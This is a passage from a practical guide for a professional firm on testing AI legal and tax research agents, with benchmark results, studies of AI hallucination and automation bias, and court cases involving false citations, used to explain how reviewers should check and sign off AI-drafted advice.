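The firm's own past questions are the best starting point because they reflect what clients ask. Staff should draw them at random, change any details that could identify a client, and give each one an "as of" date for the agent's answer. Two specialists then write answers separately and compare them. They shouldn't simply adopt the old file's conclusion, which may have been wrong. If they still disagree after discussing their answers, the agent should pass only if it reports both readings.

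A random sample will contain few of the situations where an agent is most likely to fail, so the firm should write extra questions that cover them.

| Type of question | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Past question with an agreed answer | A client's question about relief on research wages | The specialists' answer |
| Answer changed on a date | Relief on £80,000 of cloud costs for accounting years starting on 1 January 2023, 2024 and 2025 | Nil, £17,200 and £12,000 |
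| Conflicting authorities | The rate of the extra deduction, where HMRC's manual gives 130% and the statute gives 86% | 86%, with a note of the conflict |
| Missing fact | The £80,000 question without the accounting period | A request for the period before any calculation |
| No answer in the corpus | VAT on the hosting bill, when the corpus covers only corporation tax | An abstention that names what is missing |

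Questions about the law on different dates work best in sets. An agent that always applies today's law would get the 2025 question right, so that question alone would not reveal the fault.

Good test questions take a long time to prepare. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of its 413 questions on US law took about four hours of lawyers' time. At that rate, 100 questions would take about 400 hours, although a firm that starts from its own files may need less.

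Specialists also make mistakes when they write the marking criteria. According to *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), by the benchmarking company Vals AI, the legal AI company Harvey had to remove 17 criteria from a private set of 120 test tasks because no answer could satisfy them. It also had to replace a document that didn't match its task. A firm can catch many such faults by marking a specialist's answer against the criteria before testing the agent.

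If the agent can search the firm's past advice, staff must remove the files behind the test questions, or the agent may find the agreed answers and copy them. The firm should also divide the questions into two groups, using one to improve the prompt and search settings and keeping the other for the final test. If staff spend weeks adjusting the agent until it answers 50 particular questions, its score on those 50 is weak evidence of how well it will answer the next client's question.

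A test set made up only of hard questions can reveal weaknesses, but a low score on it doesn't give the error rate on ordinary work. According to Legal Support Network's *Introducing BigLaw bench*, Harvey built another of its test sets from research problems that leading models could not solve even with web search. Comparisons on that set are biased against the models used to choose the questions, since a new model might score higher only because it fails on different ones. The firm should therefore report results on the random sample separately from results on the questions it wrote to be difficult.

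### Partial credit and all-pass scoring

To mark an open-ended answer, specialists list the points that a correct answer must contain. Partial credit is the share of those points that the agent gets right. All-pass scoring counts an answer as correct only if the agent gets every point right.

Overlooking the exclusion for indirect activities led the draft to overstate the relief by £4,300. The specialists list eight points: the scheme, its start date, the 86% rate, the rule on cloud costs, the company's size, the advance notice to HMRC, the exclusion and the final figure. The draft misses the last two, so it scores 75%, or zero under all-pass scoring. The zero is a better guide to the draft's value, because a client who followed the draft would claim too much.

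An agent can earn high partial credit and still produce few usable answers. If it had an independent 95% chance of getting each of the eight points right, it would get all eight right only 66% of the time (0.95⁸). Because the chance of passing every criterion falls as criteria are added, all-pass scores from different test sets aren't comparable. In Legal Research Bench, the models passed 41.8% of the time on questions with six or fewer criteria and 15.2% on questions with thirteen or more.

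All-pass scoring fails an answer for a missing footnote just as it does for a wrong conclusion. The specialists should therefore require only what a correct answer needs, and mark the points that decide the case. The firm can then report the all-pass rate, partial credit, and the share of answers that got a deciding point wrong, alongside its counts of abstentions and needless refusals.

### How many questions are enough

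An agent that answers 100 test questions without an error could still have a true error rate of about 3%, at 95% confidence. If the questions are independent, an agent with error rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ chance of answering them all correctly, which is 5% when *p* is about 2.95%. At a 3% error rate, a firm that asks the agent 2,000 questions a year would get about 60 wrong answers.

| Questions | Errors found | Error rate still possible at 95% confidence |
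|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 4.7% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

If the agent makes no errors in the test, 3 divided by the number of questions is a good approximation of the upper 95% confidence limit on its error rate. The first row matters if the firm wants a separate result for each type of question. An agent that answers 20 date questions without an error could still get about one in seven wrong in later work.

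Similar questions add less information than different ones. If the firm runs 20 questions five times each, it gets 100 answers, but an agent that misunderstands a question will often misunderstand it all five times. With a correlation of 0.4 between answers to the same question, the 100 answers provide about as much information as 38 independent ones (100/2.6), and a perfect score would still be consistent with an error rate of up to about 7.5%.

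Reruns are still useful for measuring consistency. *TaxCalcBench* (2025), a test of how well models calculate US tax returns, used two measures from earlier benchmarks. Pass@k counts a question as correct if at least one of *k* runs succeeds, while pass^k requires all *k* to succeed. With five runs, an agent that has an independent 90% chance of being right on each run would score over 99.9% on pass@k and 59% on pass^k. An adviser usually sees only one run, so a supplier's pass@5 score would be a poor guide to how often the adviser gets a correct answer.

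To compare two versions of an agent, the firm should give both the same questions and look at the ones that only one version passes. In Legal Research Bench, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 52 questions that GPT-5.5 failed, and GPT-5.5 passed 39 that Opus failed. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 17% of the time, so the result doesn't establish which model is better.

### Legal Research Bench

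Legal Research Bench is the most detailed recent test of agents that research legal questions. Fifteen US lawyers, with an average of 15 years' experience, wrote and reviewed its 413 questions. Drozdov and colleagues at Vals AI tested 13 models released between February and June 2026. The questions cover eight areas of law, including business, criminal and family law, but not tax. They have an average of 9.4 marking criteria each. An answer passes only if it meets all the criteria for its question and every web address it cites leads to the authority claimed.

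The agents could search the open web and CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. They could also open pages, store what they had read and search the stored text. Each had up to three hours per question, though 95% of runs finished within about 50 minutes.

Another model, GPT-5.4, marked the answers. To check its marking, Drozdov and colleagues had three lawyers mark 341 criteria across 45 answers. GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of the lawyers on 87.4% of the criteria, while the lawyers' agreement with one another averaged 83.4%. GPT-5.4 was slightly too strict, so the published scores may be a little low. On whole answers, it agreed with the majority 86.7% of the time, close to the lawyers' own 87.9%. The 45 answers came from only 15 questions, which limits what can be concluded from this check.

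The table shows the three best and three worst models. The last column comes from a separate run in which the models had no tools and only one attempt.

| Model | All-pass | Partial credit | Tool calls per question | All-pass without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 85.4% | 28.7 | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 83.4% | 66.8 | 6.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5% | 85.6% | 52.1 | 7.3% |
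| Kimi K2.6 | 15.5% | 75.3% | 112.3 | 2.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 15.3% | 68.8% | 24.4 | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6% | 68.0% | 94.4 | 2.2% |

The best model earned 85.4% of the available credit but fully answered fewer than half the questions. About 41% of all failed answers missed a point that the lawyers had given the highest weight, such as the main conclusion. In 4.3% of runs, the answer met every criterion and failed only because of its sources. On one sample question about an equipment lease, Kimi K2.6 made 174 tool calls and met every criterion but cited no authority. Opus 4.8 cited eight valid authorities for the same question but missed one criterion.

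Without tools, the all-pass rate fell by an average of 22.5 points, and no model scored as high as the worst model with tools. The models evidently needed to look things up, but the run without tools also kept them from working in several steps, so the drop reflects the loss of both. Across models, more searching didn't lead to better results, as the scores of Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6 show.

Every model did worse on questions that required it to reconcile several authorities, such as conflicting precedents or rules from different states. The models passed 20.4% of these questions, compared with 29.9% of the others. The gap shrank but remained after Drozdov and colleagues adjusted for the number of criteria and sources. Surprisingly, questions about whether a rule was still good law had a pass rate of 28.7%, close to the overall average of 27.2%. This is somewhat reassuring for tax work, but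 the agents had an explicit answer date, which an adviser might forget to supply.

Newer models have done better. On 5 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the live leaderboard for Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) with 55.77%. Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Muse Spark 1.3 Max each scored 55.29%. The leaderboard uses only the 208 questions that Vals AI keeps private for testing, so the leader was ahead by a single question. Opus 4.8 scored 43.75% on those questions, close to its result on the full set.

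A firm can't judge from these results how well an agent works with a closed corpus, because the agents could search the whole web. A closed corpus would have kept out unreliable pages, but it might have lacked an authority needed for the answer.

### When to retest

The same leaderboard gives firms good reason to retest an agent whenever its model changes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 100 of the 208 questions (48.08%), while its successor, GPT-6 Sol, passed only 60 (28.85%). Claude Opus 5.5 also scored five points below Claude Opus 5, although that gap could be chance. A firm that switched to GPT-6 Sol automatically might have got a much worse research agent, even if the model had improved at other tasks.

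The firm should run the full test again after any change to the model, the main prompt or the search software. Routine additions to the corpus need only a smaller test, with questions about the affected provisions and a few others whose answers should not change. When the law changes, the specialists must update the agreed answers before the test, or the agent's correct answers will be marked wrong. The firm should also add new questions before using the agent for a new type of work.

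A short test is also worth repeating on a schedule, perhaps monthly, because a supplier may change a hosted search tool without notice. If a reviewer finds an error in live work, staff should add the question to the group they use for improving the agent. They shouldn't add it to the random sample, since they chose it because the agent had failed.

### Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

*Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), which has 1,250 tasks across 24 practice areas. Each task gives the agent a short instruction, like one a partner might give an associate, and limits it to a closed file of contracts, emails and other papers. In one task, the agent reviews a company's contracts before a $458 million takeover to find clauses that a change of owner would trigger. The rubric for this task has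 57 criteria covering nine legal issues hidden in the file.

Grupen and colleagues also use all-pass scoring. They argue that a report identifying eight of ten risks isn't 80% useful, because a missed risk could change the terms of the deal. Harvey sells legal AI and was recently valued at $11 billion, according to LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026), so results from outside the company deserve more weight.

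Three groups have published such results, using different software and judges, so their scores aren't comparable. In *Parthenon Law* (2026), the strongest existing system completed 11.8% of the public tasks. Vals AI ran the private tasks with internet access disabled. On 19 November 2026, the top-ranked model in its results, Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.30% of the criteria but completed only 27.08% of the tasks.

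Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* adds a check that matters for restricted agents by comparing each piece of work with the supplied documents. Work gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. The best system, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, scored 20.8%. Among the top 15, material hallucinations ranged from 0.03 to 1.68 per task. The model with the most, Muse Spark 1.3, met 96.0% of the criteria, the highest share in that group, but scored only 8.9%. A firm choosing from that group by the criteria alone would have picked the model most likely to mislead its reader. In an earlier version of the test, reported in Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), 13 of 28 models completed no tasks.

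These tasks mainly test how an agent handles a client's papers. A tax research agent has the harder job of finding the right provision in a large library. Firm Knowledge, a newer part of LAB, comes closer to testing this. *Recursa* (2026) describes its 250 tasks, which require the agent to search 9,288 files from a fictional law firm with 46 clients. The relevant evidence is spread over several documents, and simple keyword matching isn't enough to find it. The agent must also judge whether the evidence is complete and current. But the files are a firm's past work, so even this set doesn't test research in a closed body of legislation and guidance.

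### The 2024 tests of commercial legal tools

Magesh and colleagues published the best-known test of tools with their own legal databases in 2025, but they tested the products between March and May 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. They registered their 202 questions publicly before testing, so they couldn't later choose the ones that made the products look bad. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned a particular court, place or time, 22 contained a false assumption about the law, and 30 asked for simple facts about cases. People marked every answer by hand, and a separate marker who labelled a sample of 48 agreed with them on 85.4%.

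| Product | What it searched | Accurate | Incomplete | False statement or misgrounded citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | LexisNexis's cases, statutes and commentary | 65% | 18% | About one in six |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Westlaw's cases, statutes and regulations | About 42% | 25% | One in three |
| Ask Practical Law AI | Thomson Reuters's own articles on legal practice | About 19% | 62% | About one in six |

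An incomplete answer was a refusal, an irrelevant reply, or a correct statement without a citation.

Some errors began with the search. When asked about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a judge who never existed, Lexis+ AI found a real case with "Luther" in its name and attributed it to him. Magesh and colleagues point out that searches based on similar wording can return law from the wrong place or period, or a general rule where a special one applies.

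Other errors came from misreading the right document. Westlaw's tool sometimes gave the opposite of what a court had decided, or presented one side's argument as the court's ruling. All the products had trouble with the hierarchy of courts. One answer from Westlaw's tool had Nebraska's highest court reversing the US Supreme Court on federal law, something no state court can do. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to include a mistake.

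Before the study appeared, a Thomson Reuters executive had said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero", and LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. The LexisNexis claim was defensible only in that the links led to real documents. Thomson Reuters responded to the study by saying that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy and that the researchers had asked types of question its customers rarely ask. The study gives only limited support to that defence, because the tools did best on questions with false assumptions, which are the least typical of legal work, and still made many errors on general research.

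Later tests don't show how much these products have improved. In October 2025, Vals AI compared three smaller legal tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with ChatGPT and with lawyers on 200 US research questions. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reported that both kinds of AI matched or exceeded the lawyers' accuracy. But Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the test left out all the market leaders.

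### A trial with law students

Benchmarks test the software alone, but a firm also wants to know whether people do better work with it. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of Vincent AI, a legal research tool that retrieved legal sources before answering, and OpenAI's o1-preview, a general model that reasoned at length first. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan law school's magazine, 127 law students each completed six tasks, such as writing a legal memo or analysing a complaint. They did two with each tool and two without AI, assigned at random.

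Both tools improved the quality of the work. They also raised productivity in five of the six tasks, with statistically significant gains of 50% to 130%. In an earlier trial, reported in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently.

O1-preview deepened the students' analysis, while Vincent AI helped them without adding hallucinations. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that combining retrieval with a reasoning model could work better than either alone. Most research agents now combine the two. The result is consistent with the view that access to legal sources reduces hallucinations, but the tools differed in much more than their sources. The participants were students, and an experienced tax adviser might gain less from help with analysis or notice a false citation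 more quickly.

### Tests on tax questions

Tax has fewer tests, and none of those below evaluates an agent that researches questions in an approved corpus. TaxCalcBench covers calculating tax returns. *SteuerLLM* (2026) introduces SteuerEx, a set of 115 questions from 18 German university tax exams, with model answers and marking schemes that tax specialists checked. The questions require precise references to statutes and often combine several provisions, which makes them a useful pattern for a firm writing its own. However, exam questions normally supply all the facts, so they are a poor test of whether an agent notices when one is missing.

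*TaxPraBen* (2026) tested 19 general models on Chinese tax practice, including legal interpretation, calculation and compliance. ERNIE-3.5, Grok 3 and ChatGPT did best overall, and Chinese models had an advantage on tasks involving Chinese tax terms and policies. All three leaders are from older model generations, so the ranking is out of date. The Chinese models' advantage is still a reason for a UK firm not to assume that a model that does well on US tax will do equally well on UK tax.

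Consumer tests use more everyday questions but are smaller. In 2026 the personal finance company NerdWallet put seven questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity and collected 63 transcripts, according to *Can You Trust ChatGPT with Small Business Taxes* (2026), an article on the accounting site Beancount.io. That is three runs per question for each chatbot. Three of the questions came from practice exams for enrolled agents. In NerdWallet's *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes* (2026), its lead tax writer, Sam Taube, said that the models' arithmetic had improved a lot but that their answers to legal questions still included invented cases. NerdWallet expected that the fictional taxpayers would mostly have been fine, because tax software or an accountant would probably have caught the errors, but a firm is itself expected to catch such errors.

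### Whether restriction itself helps

Together, these studies give good evidence that models answer legal questions better with sources than without. They give much less evidence on whether an approved corpus is better than the open web, because Legal Research Bench compared web and case-law search with no search, and LAB gave every model the same closed files.

The most direct evidence on a narrow collection is discouraging. Ask Practical Law AI searched only in-house articles, and as a result 62% of its answers were incomplete. Nearly half of the rest contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim. Magesh and colleagues found that when it did respond, its answers weren't significantly more trustworthy than those of GPT-4, which had no sources. But the collection left out statutes and cases, so this result is stronger evidence of the harm from a badly chosen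 corpus than of the harm from restriction. Lexis+ AI, with a much broader collection, did far better, though it may also have used a different model and search method.

The missing comparison would give the same model the same questions, prompt, search method and time limit, and change only the documents it can search. One version of the agent would search the approved corpus, another the open web, and a third both. The third would show whether adding the web helps the agent or distracts it from the better sources in the corpus. The markers shouldn't know which version wrote each answer. They should count wrong answers and abstentions separately, because a closed corpus may reduce wrong answers by making the agent abstain more often.

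A firm with a test set could run this comparison itself. If the two main versions gave different results on 20 of 100 questions, the closed version would have to do better on at least 15 of them for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. If it did better on only 12, the firm would need more questions before it could say that restriction had improved accuracy.

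## Reviewing and signing off the work

In recent tests, even the leading legal research agents fully answered little more than half the questions, so some drafts that reach a reviewer will contain a serious error. The rules make the adviser responsible for catching it, and in Alert 2026-19 the IRS tells US tax practitioners to verify everything the AI has written. Both leave the method of checking to the firm.

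### The order of a review

A reviewer who reads the draft's prose first may let its argument shape how they judge the rest of the file. It is safer to read the question first, then note which rules and exceptions might apply, and read the prose last. Client file 3381, in which the agent concluded that relief on £80,000 of cloud costs saves £17,200, shows how this works.

The reviewer checks the facts first because a wrong one can make the legal research irrelevant. For each assumption on the list, they check that the right person has confirmed it and open the evidence. Here, an R&D share of 70% instead of 100% would cut the saving to £12,040.

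Next, the reviewer opens every authority the answer depends on. For this file, those include the provisions the agent cited and section 1119 on company size, which it never opened. The reviewer reads each provision in full, in the version that applies to the client's dates, because a condition two subsections later may qualify the sentence the agent copied.

In the third step, the reviewer independently searches for contrary or missing authority. The reviewer then recalculates the figures from the invoices and the statute, because checking only that 25% of £68,800 is £17,200 would not show whether the rate and the £68,800 are correct.

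By the time the reviewer reads the draft, he or she knows what it ought to say and only has to check whether it sounds more certain than the authorities support and whether the client will see the important assumptions. If a person or an AI tool later edits the draft, the software should rerun the citation checks and the reviewer should read the changes.

### Searching for what the agent missed

The independent search matters most because a reviewer who only follows the agent's citations sees only what the agent found. The draft that missed the exclusion for indirect activities overstated the saving by £4,300, even though every citation was sound. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes AI mistakes ranging from fake cases to arguments that quietly hurt the client. Looking up the citations catches only the fake cases.

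The reviewer should search before reading the agent's log, since the agent's queries may lead the reviewer to look in the same places. Useful starting points that don't depend on the agent's choice of words are the list of contents for that part of the Act, the provisions that refer to the cited sections, a textbook chapter on the relief, and a search for cases on each deciding section.

This search should also go beyond the approved corpus. If the corpus lacks a court decision, searching it again won't find the decision. Anything the reviewer finds elsewhere is only a lead until he or she has read the original source. The corpus owner also needs to know about the gap.

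The log becomes useful once the reviewer has finished searching. If the agent opened the exclusion and rejected it, the workpaper should include the reason. If the exclusion never appeared in the search results, the firm has found a fault that may affect other files.

### How deep the review should go

| | Familiar question | New or unsettled question |
|---|---|---|
| Small amount | One reviewer checks the main facts, deciding authorities and figures, with a short search for exceptions | A specialist carries out the whole review |
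| Large amount | A specialist carries out the whole review and sees evidence for every material fact | A second specialist also researches the question without seeing the draft, and the two compare answers |

How closely work is reviewed should depend on how novel the question is as well as how much money is at stake, because the firm's tests are a weaker guide to questions unlike those in the test set. The amount at stake should include repeated use. A £500 error in a standard note sent to 400 clients adds up to £200,000, even though the amount in each file is small.

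The firm should also pick some small, familiar files at random for the full review. Otherwise it won't learn how many errors the shorter review misses.

### What the sign-off should record

A line that reads "Reviewed, P. Shah" doesn't show how much checking the reviewer did. Tax Adviser's *The ethics of AI* (2026) recommends recording on file the steps staff took to verify AI output, and having a suitably qualified person sign off all advice. *Taiwo v Homelets of Bath Ltd*, a note by the law firm CMS on a High Court case, warns that the professional risk falls on the solicitor who writes or reviews a document with false citations. It advises solicitors to be able to show evidence of their checks.

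A useful record for file 3381 might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reviewer | P. Shah, corporation tax specialist, 22 September 2026, 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Version | Draft 3, with its checksum |
| Facts | A1 changed to 70% after reading usage records; A2, A3 and A5 confirmed by J. Moss, evidence attached |
| Unclear law | A4 accepted by the R&D specialist, reasons attached |
| Authorities read | Sections 1044, 1119 and 1125 in the versions for this period; Appointed Day Regulations 2024 |
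| Independent search | Contents of Part 13, cross-references, one textbook, one case search; found the exclusion for indirect activities, and the records show none within the 70% |
| Figures | Recalculated from the invoices: £12,040 |
| Not reviewed | Whether the projects are R&D (A6) |
| Decision | Not to go to the client until the R&D specialist confirms A6 |

The "Not reviewed" entry shows the workpaper's scope limit next to the signature. The version matters because a signature on draft 3 doesn't show that anyone read draft 4.

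### How many errors get past the reviewer

Suppose the agent drafts 200 memos, 40 of which contain a material error, and the firm sends out all 200 after review. If the reviewer catches and corrects 80% of the errors, 8 of the memos sent out (4%) are still wrong. If the reviewer catches and corrects 50%, 20 of them (10%) are still wrong.

Checking citations, however carefully, does not catch omissions. If 10 of the 40 errors are omissions, a reviewer who checks every citation perfectly but never searches independently will miss all 10. A search that found six of them would reduce the number missed to four.

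A better agent can also lead to worse results if reviewers become less careful. Suppose an upgrade cuts the number of wrong memos from 40 to 20, but the reviewer relaxes and catches 50% of them instead of 80%. Ten wrong memos would go out instead of eight. There is some evidence that people miss more errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reading a memo is a different task, but a reviewer who has approved 50 sound drafts may well read the next one less closely.

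A firm can estimate its reviewers' catch rate by planting errors in a few drafts, with the reviewers' general agreement, and removing any they miss before the advice goes out. If reviewers catch 24 of 30, the estimate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 92%. The planted errors should include missing exceptions as well as wrong rates, because missing exceptions are harder to spot.

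### Experiments on people checking AI work

Citations can make readers trust an answer without checking it. For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 people online, who each asked a system built on GPT-4 ten questions of their own. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the researchers replaced the relevant links with links from other people's questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

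Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without, and five citations raised trust no more than one. They trusted answers with irrelevant citations less than answers with relevant ones, but Ding and colleagues conclude that even irrelevant citations raised trust compared with having none. That effect seems to depend on participants not checking the citations. When they had checked the irrelevant citations, average trust was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that could be due to chance.

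Participants checked citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or 9.8%, and a "check" meant no more than hovering over the citation number to see the web address. These were members of the public with nothing at stake, so a tax reviewer should do better. But a draft full of section numbers may still look more reliable than it is.

Professionals also follow wrong advice from software. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 19.8% right and even the most experienced got only 45.5%.

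Training may not solve this. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The doctors worked through six cases with recommendations from GPT-4o. For one group, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the group whose recommendations had no inserted errors.

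*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports similar trouble among consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About 84% of consultants without AI correctly solved a business problem that the researchers had designed to mislead GPT-4, compared with 60% to 70% of those with AI. A short introduction to using the model did not improve the results.

Explanations help only if they make checking easier. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people AI advice on tasks that included law school admission questions. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. But *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 731 participants, in which people solved mazes with AI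 help. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much quicker to check. In a workpaper, putting the statutory sentence beside the 86% figure makes the figure easier to check, whereas a fluent paragraph on why the relief applies may only persuade the reviewer to accept it.

Some evidence also supports having reviewers think before they read the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made 199 participants do this, for example by committing to a decision before they saw the AI's. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but participants liked them less. Reviewers under time pressure may therefore skip such a step unless the software requires it.

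Reviewers can also trust AI too little. In *Man Versus Machine* (2022), Commerford, Dennis and colleagues gave auditors evidence that contradicted a client's estimate. The auditors proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from an AI system than when it came from a human specialist. A reviewer might likewise dismiss an agent's warning about an adverse case because it came from a machine.

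None of these experiments asked tax specialists to check a cited memo, so their percentages can't be used as the catch rate for the 200 memos. In the small trial by Queen and colleagues, reviewers with an audit agent and checkpoints found far more planted errors, which suggests that better tools could raise the catch rate. Planting errors in the firm's own files is still the most direct way to measure it.

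### Review time and time saved

Suppose a junior takes six hours to research a memo and a partner takes one hour to review it. With the agent, the junior spends half an hour preparing the question and the partner spends two and a half hours reviewing the memo. Total time falls from seven hours to three. But if the junior costs £100 an hour and the partner £300, the cost falls only from £900 to £800. The cost saving disappears if the review takes 2 hours 50 minutes or more.

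The firm could save another £450 a memo, or £90,000 over 200 memos, by cutting the partner's review to one hour. But if the shorter review caught 50% of the errors instead of 80%, 12 more wrong memos would get through. The cut would then save money overall only if each missed error cost the firm less than £7,500 on average, and a single penalty or negligence claim could easily exceed that. A better way to save money is to have a junior open the authorities and recalculate the figures, and keep the partner's time for the independent search and the judgement.

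Firms should record the time spent on research and on review separately, because people can misjudge how much time AI saves them. In METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but that error is still a reason to use timesheets rather than rely on people's estimates.

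### Whether juniors can learn to review

Reviewers have traditionally learned by doing the research first. Someone who has spent an afternoon struggling with the definitions of a relief knows where exceptions tend to appear. If the agent does that work, juniors may become reviewers without this experience.

Experiments in other fields give some grounds for concern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic (2026) had 52 software engineers, most of them junior, learn an unfamiliar programming library. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used an AI assistant averaged 50%, and those who had not averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the part of the quiz most similar to review. Participants who asked the assistant about concepts did better than those who had it write everything.

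Experienced people may lose skills too. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied clinics in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths. In procedures without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4% before the clinics introduced it to 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so another change may explain the fall.

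Juniors may still be able to learn to review, but these results suggest that they need deliberate practice. The firm can have them research some questions without the agent and then compare their answers with the agent's drafts. Old drafts with planted errors would also make good exercises, especially if juniors have to spot a missing provision. This practice takes up some of the time the agent saves, and the firm should budget for it.

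### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In July 2025, Deloitte Australia delivered a report on the IT system behind the government's welfare compliance rules. According to the IRS alert, which uses the report as a warning, it contained invented quotations attributed to a judge and references to nonexistent reports. Going Concern's *In New AI Guidelines, IRS Politely Suggests You Not Make Up Sources* reproduces part of the alert. Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which had commissioned the report, show that an academic had raised the errors with a journalist.

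Deloitte (2025) explained in a letter of 2 September that its team had used AI at the end of the project to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. The team had given the tools its full source list. Staff had been trained to check AI output against sources, and their review corrected some errors but not all. Six weeks later, Deloitte apologised and accepted that its team had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. The letter implies that the review missed some errors, while the apology suggests that the proper review did not take place.

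According to Deloitte, the tools introduced the errors when they tidied the references. If so, restricting the research to approved sources would not have prevented them. Looking up every reference would have caught the works that did not exist, and comparing each quotation with its source would have caught the invented quotations, but only if both checks were done after the last edit.

Deloitte refunded A$97,587 of the A$440,000 contract, about 22%, according to a press release from the Greens party, *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), which cites evidence to a Senate hearing. According to a notice on the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the first corrected version, in September 2025, fixed a small number of references and footnotes. The department replaced that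 version with another in February 2026.

### An invented rule that passed two reviewers

The High Court's judgment in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026) gives an unusually full account of a failed review, because the law firm, Pinsent Masons, had kept the AI tool's records. A judge had asked what power the court had to release a liquidator from liability. A junior solicitor put the question to the firm's AI tool, which generated false wording for rule 12.37(5) of the insolvency rules. Its output repeatedly included advice to check the text on legislation.gov.uk, but the junior apparently never did.

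The junior emailed the wording to a senior associate without mentioning AI. The senior associate had previously looked for such a power and not found one, so she assumed that the junior had found something she had missed. The partner assumed the wording was correct and replied that the letter looked "good to go". The senior associate then gave the letter only a cursory review because the partner had already checked it. Neither of them opened the rule, but the judge did and found that it dealt with who may make an application.

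In the calculation for the 200 memos, two independent reviewers who each caught 50% of errors would let through 10 errors, compared with 20 for one reviewer. In this case, the first review made the second weaker. A reviewer who opened rule 12.37(5) would have caught the error in a minute, as would software that compared the quotation with the official text. Labeling the draft as AI-written might have prompted someone to check.

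The firm's reply to the judge's next query made matters worse. The junior drafted it with the same tool, and it described the false quotation as a summary of several provisions. This time the senior associate checked the provisions, but she did not read the 59 pages of AI transcripts, which would have shown her how the wording had arisen. A reviewer explaining an error should therefore read the log first.

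The judge said his ruling should serve as a public admonishment of the firm and the senior lawyers, the Law Gazette reported, and the firm referred itself to its regulator. SCC Online's *Verify Before You File* (2026) notes that a clear explanation and a proper apology might have led the court to treat the matter as a regrettable error.

### False citations in courts and tax tribunals

In *Ayinde* (2025), the English High Court dealt with two cases involving false authorities. In one, a housing claim, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, *Al-Haroun*, a solicitor had relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 authorities did not exist. The court held that lawyers must check AI research whether they did it themselves or relied on someone else who did. A database lookup would have caught the invented authorities in both cases. A rule that material from a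 client can never count as legal authority would also have stopped those in *Al-Haroun*.

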